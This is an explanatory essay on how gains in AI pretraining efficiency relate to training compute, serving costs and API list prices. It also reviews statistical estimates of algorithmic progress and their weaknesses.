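# Pretraining efficiency, cheaper AI models of equal capability, and what a price cut says about progress

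## What "cheaper at equal capability" means

Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic or software progress, and it comes from better training methods and better data. The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen over the same years. The two trends overlap but are distinct, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

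Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model at half the price of the old one, with scores only slightly higher. This could be fast progress, because the same work now costs half as much. It could also mean that the developer has run out of ways to make the model smarter and has turned to cutting costs. To tell which, we need to know what got cheaper and what the developer did with the savings.

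### From computation to ability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the million tokens. How the model processes its input depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks and for public use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, such as correct mathematics or working code.

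Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Pretraining a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations.

More compute gives better models, and the improvement is regular enough to plot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

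L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. Each equal reduction in these errors takes a larger increase in N or D than the last. A plot of performance against training compute is called a scaling curve.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, illustrated such a curve with made-up round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. Real curves are messier, but this one is enough to show what an efficiency gain is. Dollars can stand in for compute as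 long as the price of computation stays constant.

### A better method moves the curve

Now suppose researchers find a method that halves the compute needed for every score. The 40% model then costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. On a plot of score against compute, where each step along the bottom multiplies compute by ten, every point on the line moves left by the same distance.

The developer can use this to train another 40% model and save $5 million, or it can keep spending $10 million and get the model that used to cost $20 million, which on this curve solves about 46% of the tasks. It can also choose anything in between, such as spending $7 million on a model that solves about 43%. Although the invention is the same in each case, an outsider who saw only the first choice would say that costs had halved, and one who saw only the second would say that the model had improved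 by six points and that nothing had got cheaper.

The standard definition of an efficiency gain uses the first point of view. Ho and colleagues call an algorithm two times better if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Some historical gains were far larger. In 2020, OpenAI researchers calculated that the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, had needed 61 times less training compute to outperform a translation system from three years earlier.

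The second point of view leads to the idea of effective compute, which is the training compute used multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. A developer that spends $10 million with the improved method has as much effective compute as one that spends $20 million with the old method. Successive gains multiply, so a twofold improvement followed by a 1.5-fold one makes a threefold improvement. The OpenAI researchers compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, except that compute gains value over time, because the same number of operations produced better results in 2019 than in 2012.

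Anson Ho pointed out in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the picture of a line sliding sideways is a simplification. A new method may also make the line steeper, so that it helps large training runs more than small ones. With such a scale-dependent gain, the size of the efficiency gain depends on which results are compared. Suppose both methods score 20% at $1 million, but each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points with the old method and 25 with the new one. The old method reaches 60% at $100 million, and the new one reaches it at about $40 million, a gain of 2.5 times. But the new method scores 70% at $100 million, and the old method would need about $316 million to match that, a gain of 3.2 times. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho (2024) had already complained that people confuse matching old results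 with new methods and matching new results with old methods, and that there was little reliable experimental evidence on how much the two comparisons differ.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different problem. It can dramatically cut the compute needed to reach a given score. But as Epoch AI's newsletter notes, it doesn't let a developer go beyond the strongest model it already has, so the effective compute that distillation seems to add can't be used to build a more capable model.

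### Four things people call the cost of AI

In public discussion, "the cost of AI" may mean any of four things: the compute, or money, needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability; the serving cost, or what a provider spends to run a model of that level for users; the list price, or what the provider charges per million tokens; and the cost of training the best model at each date.

The table continues with Amodei's curve. It assumes that a method's efficiency doubles and a developer's training budget triples every year. The serving costs and prices are also invented.

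| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model that scores 40% | $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Serving cost at 40%, per million tokens | $4 | $2 | $1 |
| List price at 40%, per million tokens | $8 | $5 | $3 |
| Training the developer's best model | $10 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| Score of the best model | 40% | 56% | 71% |

Models at the 40% level get cheaper every year. The best model in year 3 costs nine times as much to train as the best model in year 1, but it is also more capable. Its effective compute is 36 times as large, with a factor of nine from higher spending and a factor of four from better methods. Amodei thinks AI companies behave roughly this way in practice.

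Each of the four quantities can be misread in its own way. For training cost at a fixed level of capability, Willison (2026) relays an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests with about three hours of training on eight chips, for around $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. But part of that fall comes from faster chips and cheaper rental, which a strict measure of efficiency excludes because it counts operations rather than dollars.

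A cost figure also depends on which spending it includes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model cost about $6 million, and many people compared that with the billions American companies spend. Amodei objected that the $6 million covers one training run, while the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned, most of them for research and other models, had cost on the order of $1 billion. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of data, staff and computing for a leading system developed from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

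Serving cost is a running expense, mainly chips and electricity, and it depends on the size of the model and how efficiently the provider uses its hardware. List price also depends on business decisions. In the table, the serving cost falls to a quarter while the price falls only to three eighths, so the provider's margin widens. The price could as easily have fallen by more than the cost, because a company that wants customers can cut its price without any technical improvement.

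The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, which varies between models. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, ran both at their most thorough setting. Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol on the company's general test suite, but only about 15% more on its coding suite, where it used a third of the tokens. Astra also scored higher on both suites. The size of the price increase therefore depends on whether one measures it per token or per task, and on which tasks.

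### Equal on which measure?

All of this assumes that we can tell when two models are equally capable. In practice, it means they are equal on some measure, such as the loss on a body of text, the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that averages several benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 show that whether two models count as equally capable can depend on the choice of tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave both models 53 points on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index. Astra was ahead on work in a computer terminal, 59.1% to 52.0%, and on automating business workflows, while Fable did better on long office projects and scientific programming. A few days earlier, on version 4.2, Fable was alone in first place. For version 4.3, the company switched to a harder terminal test and replaced a banking test with the workflow one. Sebastian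 Raschka, who keeps a gallery of these scores, warns that differences between index versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which uses that group's own index, Astra led 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Models that do well on one test mostly do well on others, so the measures are not arbitrary. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests always put models in the same order. Between tests of different kinds, it was still 0.68. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The next factor was much weaker, at the edge of statistical significance. Models high on this factor were good at multi-step computer work but comparatively poor at vision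 and advanced mathematics, and the highest were all versions of Claude. The Astra and Fable scores of September 2026 fit that older pattern rather well.

How quickly training gets cheaper depends on the score held fixed as well as the test. Ho cites an analysis of image recognition in which the time for the required compute to halve differed about tenfold depending on the score. A statement like "training costs halve every so many months" is therefore incomplete without the test and the score.

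Holding the score fixed has the advantage of relying less on how well the test measures ability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure is a true scale of ability. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. This is a serious objection to any claim that models have become twice as capable. It is a weaker objection to a claim that the same score now takes half the compute, because compute is counted in operations, which are a proper unit, and the score is only a fixed threshold. But developers may have trained their models for the test, in which case the compute per point falls faster than the compute per unit of useful work.

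The same caution applies to buyers. Astra and Fable both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task, 57% less than Fable's $7.63. Someone whose work resembles the long office projects, where Fable was ahead, would pay less for Astra but get a somewhat weaker model for that work.

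## How a training gain reaches the price of running a model

A better training method doesn't change the cost of running an existing model. It lowers serving costs only if the developer uses it to train an equally capable model that is cheaper to run, usually because it is smaller. The effect on prices therefore depends on how much smaller the new model can be.

### The square-root rule

Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many per token, because the training algorithm must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. That is where the six in C ≈ 6ND comes from. The counterpart for running a model, where N is again the number of parameters, is:

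serving compute ≈ 2N per token

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those active parameters. The number of training tokens, D, appears in the training formula but not in this one, so training on more data adds a one-time cost, while a larger model also costs the developer more each time someone uses it.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best split of a training budget between model size and data. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Earlier guidance had put most extra compute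 into size, so correcting it was an efficiency gain. Researchers call a model trained this way compute-optimal, and the usual rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

If a model with N parameters is trained on 20N tokens, training compute is 6N × 20N = 120N², so the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute. A compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain. If a new method makes pretraining four times as efficient, the same capability takes only 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Training compute falls to a quarter, but the compute for each served token falls only by half, from 200 billion operations to 100 billion.

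By the same arithmetic, a training gain of 3× a year implies a serving gain of about 1.7× a year. After four years, training would take 1/81 as much compute and serving 1/9 as much.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Using the lowest value instead of one half only changes 1.73× a year to 1.66×. The rule also roughly fits language models published since 2012. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* found that their compute for a single use was usually close to the square root of their training compute, though with a lot of scatter.

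### When the rule fails

The rule's most important assumption is that the new method saves parameters and data equally. Suppose instead that a cleaner dataset makes each token worth four of the old ones and changes nothing else. By the loss formula, the cheapest way to reach the old loss is then to train a model of the old size on a quarter of the tokens, and that model costs as much to run as before. If a new architecture makes each parameter worth four instead, the cheapest way is to train a model with a quarter of the parameters on the same number of tokens, and that model costs less to run.

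| Source of a fourfold training gain | Parameters | Training tokens | Serving compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token is worth four | 100 billion | 0.5 trillion | Unchanged |
| Tokens and parameters are each worth two | 50 billion | 1 trillion | Half |
| Each parameter is worth four | 25 billion | 2 trillion | A quarter |

Some evidence suggests that better data belongs in the middle row, although it seems to fit the top one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several ways of selecting training data. With every method, the best ratio stayed at around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute grew. If selection had only made tokens more valuable, the ratio should have dropped. This supports the square root, but the paper covers only one kind of data improvement, on two collections of text.

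The serving formula is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes the cost of a token as proportional to model size when the context, the preceding text the model takes into account, is short. With long contexts, much of the computation goes into attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor V3.2, so under the formula it would be more expensive to run, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as many operations per token because of a new attention design. The developer could have made this large cut in serving cost without any gain in pretraining efficiency.

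### Training longer to serve more cheaply

A compute-optimal model is the cheapest to train at its level of capability. It is usually not the cheapest to train and then run for millions of users. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the difference. They fixed the loss, using the formula and coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, and looked for the N and D that minimise training and serving compute together:

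6ND + 2N × (tokens served over the model's lifetime)

For a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters, and with 10 trillion tokens to serve, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. It cuts total compute by 28%, which implies roughly these amounts:

| | Compute-optimal | Smaller, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
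| Training compute | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Compute to serve 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Total | 8.8 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |

The developer uses 29% more compute for training and 55% less for serving. After about 2.5 trillion served tokens, the savings make up for the extra training. The benefit is small if the model gets little use. For a 7-billion-parameter model that will serve only 100 billion tokens, the best alternative has 6 billion parameters and is trained on 1.18 times as much data.

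More data can't fully make up for a smaller model, because the error due to model size grows as the model shrinks, and more data can't remove it. With the published coefficients, a model below about a tenth of the compute-optimal size could never reach the target loss, however much text it was trained on. Epoch AI estimates that the useful range extends to about a fivefold cut in serving compute, which requires about 16 times the training compute.

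The numbers probably overstate the gain somewhat at extreme ratios of training tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving as the ratio rose, but a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra data would help. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also found that two of the five published coefficients were significantly off. I would not rely much on the second digit of the 28%, but the direction of the effect seems right, and developers clearly act on it. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

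A developer can also combine the trade in the table with a real efficiency gain. If it has the fourfold gain from before, halves the model, and then makes the trade, training compute falls by a factor of 3.1 and serving compute by a factor of 4.4. So serving compute can fall by more than training compute, which the square-root rule would seem to rule out.

### Running only part of the model

Developers can also reduce N in the serving formula without shrinking the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers consist of separate blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

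This saves training compute too. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) varied the active share from 100% down to 0.8% while holding compute fixed, and the loss kept falling as the share shrank. The advantage over a dense model, in which every parameter is active, grew with the compute budget, so the gain is scale-dependent.

A mixture-of-experts design can cut the cost of serving a model by less than the count of active parameters suggests, because a chip has to fetch parameters from memory as well as compute with them. For a single user's next token, the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' tokens in one batch, so that they can all use the same fetch. In a mixture-of-experts model, the tokens are split among the experts, so fewer tokens use each fetch. Epoch AI estimates that active parameters determine the cost when a provider reads input, or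 generates output slowly in large batches. When the provider generates output quickly, by Epoch AI's estimate, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), of the chip maker AMD, are more pessimistic in *The qs Inequality*. They point out that all the experts have to sit in memory, which leaves less room for the cache, the stored results for each token that a model has already read. Batches then get smaller and the scattering gets worse. They calculate that, with 128,000 tokens of context, a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would produce 4.5 times as many tokens on the same hardware. This figure comes from a model of the hardware rather than a test, and the dense model would need much more training compute. The penalty should also shrink as caches do. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*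 (2026) needs about a quarter as much cache space per token as V4-Flash.

V4.1-Flash is also a good check on the square-root rule, because DeepSeek published its size and training data. Before post-training, it was about as good as V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters to generate output and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, some of them from images, which took about 4.3 × 10²⁴. Training compute fell by a factor of 2.2, so the rule predicts a 1.5-fold fall in serving compute. The active parameters fell threefold for output. They fell sixfold for input, because most input tokens skip half of the network. DeepSeek attributes some of the improvement to better training data, but it also trained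 a smaller model on more tokens and redesigned the architecture to reduce serving costs.

### From compute to list price

Even an exact count of operations doesn't give a price. Very roughly:

list price per token ≈ operations per token × chip cost per operation ÷ utilization × markup

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the provider achieves. Each of these terms can change even if training methods do not.

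*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the price of chips for a given performance falls by about 30% a year. Shorter number formats also reduce the cost of running a model. DeepSeek's engineers count an 8-bit operation as half the work of a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. A provider can often convert a finished model to a shorter format, though this may reduce its quality.

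Sardana and colleagues cite utilization of 40–60% for training but as little as 1% for generating output, where each token has to wait for the one before. Input tokens can be processed together, so their utilization is close to that of training, which helps explain why providers charge less for them. In one of their examples, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more operations than the alternative that uses the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative. A provider can also lower its cost per token by making users wait longer for answers, a trade-off that Erdil (2025) models in *Inference economics of language models*.

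Caching lets a provider reuse stored results when a user resends a long document, instead of processing it again. Gundlach and colleagues put cached tokens at around a tenth of the ordinary price. For an AI agent that rereads its own history at every step, a better cache can save more money than a smaller model.

The number of tokens a model uses per answer can raise or lower what the user pays. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compares models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. To reach the same score on a set of hard science questions, the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens and the larger one 111,300. By the square-root rule, each token from the smaller model should take about a third as much compute, but it needed 14 times as many tokens, so its answers took about 4.5 times as much compute overall.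 Newer models can also need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, but reaching that score was still roughly three times cheaper.

The price of running a model also includes a markup, which has to cover research and past training runs as well as profit. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an operating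 profit of $974 million became a loss over the same two quarters. The ratio includes compute for research, so it isn't the margin on serving customers, but it fell a good deal in three months for reasons unrelated to training efficiency.

### Working back from a price

If gains are balanced, training is compute-optimal and everything else is fixed, theory predicts that serving cost falls by the square root of the training gain. This is a reasonable default for estimating how a known training gain affects prices. It is unreliable for inferring a training gain from a price decline, because squaring the decline also squares the effect of any other factors that contributed to it. For example, applying it to the threefold fall in V4.1-Flash's active parameters for output would imply a ninefold saving in training compute, about four times the actual saving.

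The price of a given level of capability could halve because of a fourfold gain in pretraining efficiency. It could also halve without any new training method, if a developer spent 29% more on training a smaller model, switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, or cut its markup. An unchanged price doesn't show that training methods have stalled, because a gain that only reduces the data needed for training doesn't change the cost of running the model.

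Gundlach and colleagues look separately at models with downloadable weights, which any provider can host, so competition keeps markups low. They then divide out the falling price of chips. The result is a fairly clean measure of software progress in the broad sense, but it still combines better pretraining with longer training, distillation, sparser models and better serving software. To separate these, we need to know how the developers trained the models.

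## Statistical studies of released models

Most estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient come from studies of released models. Researchers use each model's release date, performance and training compute to work out how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the published estimates at 3× to 60× a year. Over two years, those rates would produce a ninefold reduction in compute at the low end and a 3,600-fold reduction at the high end.

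### Adding time to a scaling law

The usual baseline is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected data on more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and each had a measured loss on a standard text, either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older research collection.

The loss formula has no date in it, so they replaced the parameters N and the training tokens D with effective amounts that grow over time even when the real ones stay fixed:

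effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. A fitting program searches for the values of g, h and the other constants that best reproduce the measured losses. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

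Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Pooling the ten best versions barely changed the central estimate but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months is equivalent to 256× a year.

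A recalculation with updated data has since widened the interval to 1.5× to 64× a year, with the same central estimate, according to Anson Ho's 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. The economist Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the original code, but it made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for gains of roughly 2× to 6× a year, which is close to the original interval.

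Extended over nine years, the trend implies that 2014 methods would need about 22,000 times as much compute as 2023 methods to reach the same performance. Nobody has observed a gain that large. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything close to a modern budget. They estimate that the Transformer alone was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress. Epoch AI's summary of the work attributes another 8 to 16 months of progress to correcting the balance between model size and data. Together, these two changes account for roughly 30% of the nine years of progress.

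The equation can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, since either one lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. Separating either effect from that of scale is also hard, because models got bigger in the same years that methods improved.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

A simpler approach starts with a score, say 40 points on an index. The researcher finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fits a line through their compute and release dates. If the first model took 10²⁵ operations and the lowest figure a year later was 10²⁴, the compute required fell tenfold in a year. The researcher then repeats this for other scores to get a slope for each.

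*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, MIRI, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The median slope was 16× a year, so the compute needed halved every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the slopes across score levels, weighting some levels more than others by judgement, and got about 60×. For the following year, Scher expected 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

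Scher calculates that Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after training with about 7.8 × 10²³, an 11-fold saving, or about 47× at an annual rate. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so the extra computation in use offsets some of the saving in training.

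### One scale for many benchmarks

Good models soon get nearly everything right on a given benchmark, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, higher on easier benchmarks and lower on harder ones. Because models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, even two models with no benchmark in common can be compared, much as chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents.

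With capability on one scale, they could write:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much a model gains from extra compute when nothing else changes, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. The study found three such families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year.

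Everything depends on k, and the families disagree about it. The first two imply 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. If compute buys little capability, as it seems to in the Llama 3.1 family, better methods have to explain more of the improvement. The paper's appendix shows how far other reasonable choices move the result:

| Choice | Compute reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 6× | 1× to 50× |
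| Main method, distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Main method, but tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, tracking the most capable | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models, tracking the most efficient | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Lines through models of similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Simple regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |

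The two lowest estimates are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimating k from all models at once attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. This suggests the true figure is above 3×, but it doesn't show that 6× is right.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different measure of capability, the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ten times the training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. On those figures, compute alone would have had to grow about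 14-fold a year to produce the trend. It grew about fourfold, so better methods have to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

Their 95% interval is wide, from about 2× to 37× a year, again because the effect of compute is estimated from only two model families. Time horizons have an advantage over the Wikipedia loss used in the 2024 estimate, because they reflect post-training and are closer to useful work.

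Comparing two models trained five years apart gives a rough check on these estimates. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, and got an improvement of 2× to 5× a year, or about 32× to 3,000× over five years. This check covers only one pair of models on one exam, but it doesn't depend on fitting a trend line to a handful of points.

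### Estimates from 2026

Papers from 2026 mostly reuse these numbers. *The Closing Window* takes its range from the studies above. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the estimate of 6× but uses 3× in its own calculation. DeepSeek is one of the few developers that disclosed enough to compare its 2026 models, but the 2.2-fold saving from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash is weak evidence of the rate across the industry because it comes from a single generation of one company's models.

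*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the 2024 study's training gain of 2.7× a year with an estimate that software improvements cut the price of running open models by 3.22× a year. It takes the similarity of the two numbers as a sign that two measurements of efficiency agree. But by the square-root rule, a training gain of 2.7× a year would cut serving costs only about 1.6×, so the numbers may be close only because other savings also lowered prices.

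The largest set of recent data seems at first to contradict the high estimates. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for thousands of open models released from 2022 to March 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this curve on one period and checked whether models from the next period beat it. On four of six benchmarks, covering knowledge and general reasoning, hardly more models beat it than expected. The curve kept rising only in competition mathematics. If methods improve several-fold a year, one would expect the best scores for a given amount of compute to rise on every benchmark.

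One reason is that most of the periods lasted only three months. At 3× a year, the compute requirement falls by just 24% in three months, which would be hard to see in such scores. Also, many of the models are new versions of older pretrained ones, and post-training doesn't give them the benefit of newer pretraining methods. The result still counts against the idea that the compute needed for every ability falls at the same rapid pace. A rate of 60× a year would cut the requirement by almost two thirds in three months, and that should have been visible.

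### Weak points in the data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually don't disclose how much compute they use, so researchers either estimate it or leave their models out. The line for a given score has to start with the first model that reached it. If that model is missing, the line starts with a later one, which may have used more compute or less. Because the method keeps only the model that used the least compute at each point, a model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to end up on the line.

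With so few points, the slopes can be absurd. Epoch AI notes that one of Scher's score levels gives an improvement of 30,000× a year. Comparing xAI's Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5 gives an even steeper slope. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in compute every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×, in a year. The difference arose because the two companies had different methods and the less efficient one released its model first, not because training methods improved fivefold in a month. Such cases have little effect on the median of many slopes but can distort the average, so Scher's median of 16× deserves more weight than the average of 60× in the title.

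Differences between developers can also bias fitted equations. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers working at the same date have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers decide how much to train partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes all of their models' advantage to data, and progress over time looks slower than it was. If those developers use less data instead, data looks less useful than it is, and progress looks faster than it was.

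Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true improvement in methods at 45% a year. The standard estimate was 16.5% when quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill offers one clue to the direction of the real error. In controlled experiments that keep the method the same, the exponent β that describes the benefit of more data is about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so if the fit put β nine times too low, it put the rate nine times too high. Compute requirements would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months. The researcher who led the 2024 study calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

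A correction that large is probably wrong. Ho and colleagues mostly left out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Without E, the equation has to describe the total loss, which falls by a smaller percentage than the removable part, and this alone makes the exponents smaller. The term for time shrinks too, so its ratio to the exponents can still be right. Ho and colleagues report that including E didn't change their halving times. And if requirements halved only every six years, five years of progress could hardly explain the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Whitfill's argument is a good reason to distrust the narrow interval around 3×, but it is only weak evidence that progress has been very slow.

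Developers may also train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier and not a statistically significant difference. But by the paper's conversion, 0.12 units equals about a factor of two in training compute, so a bias too small to detect in the scores could still noticeably inflate a rate of progress measured over a year or two.

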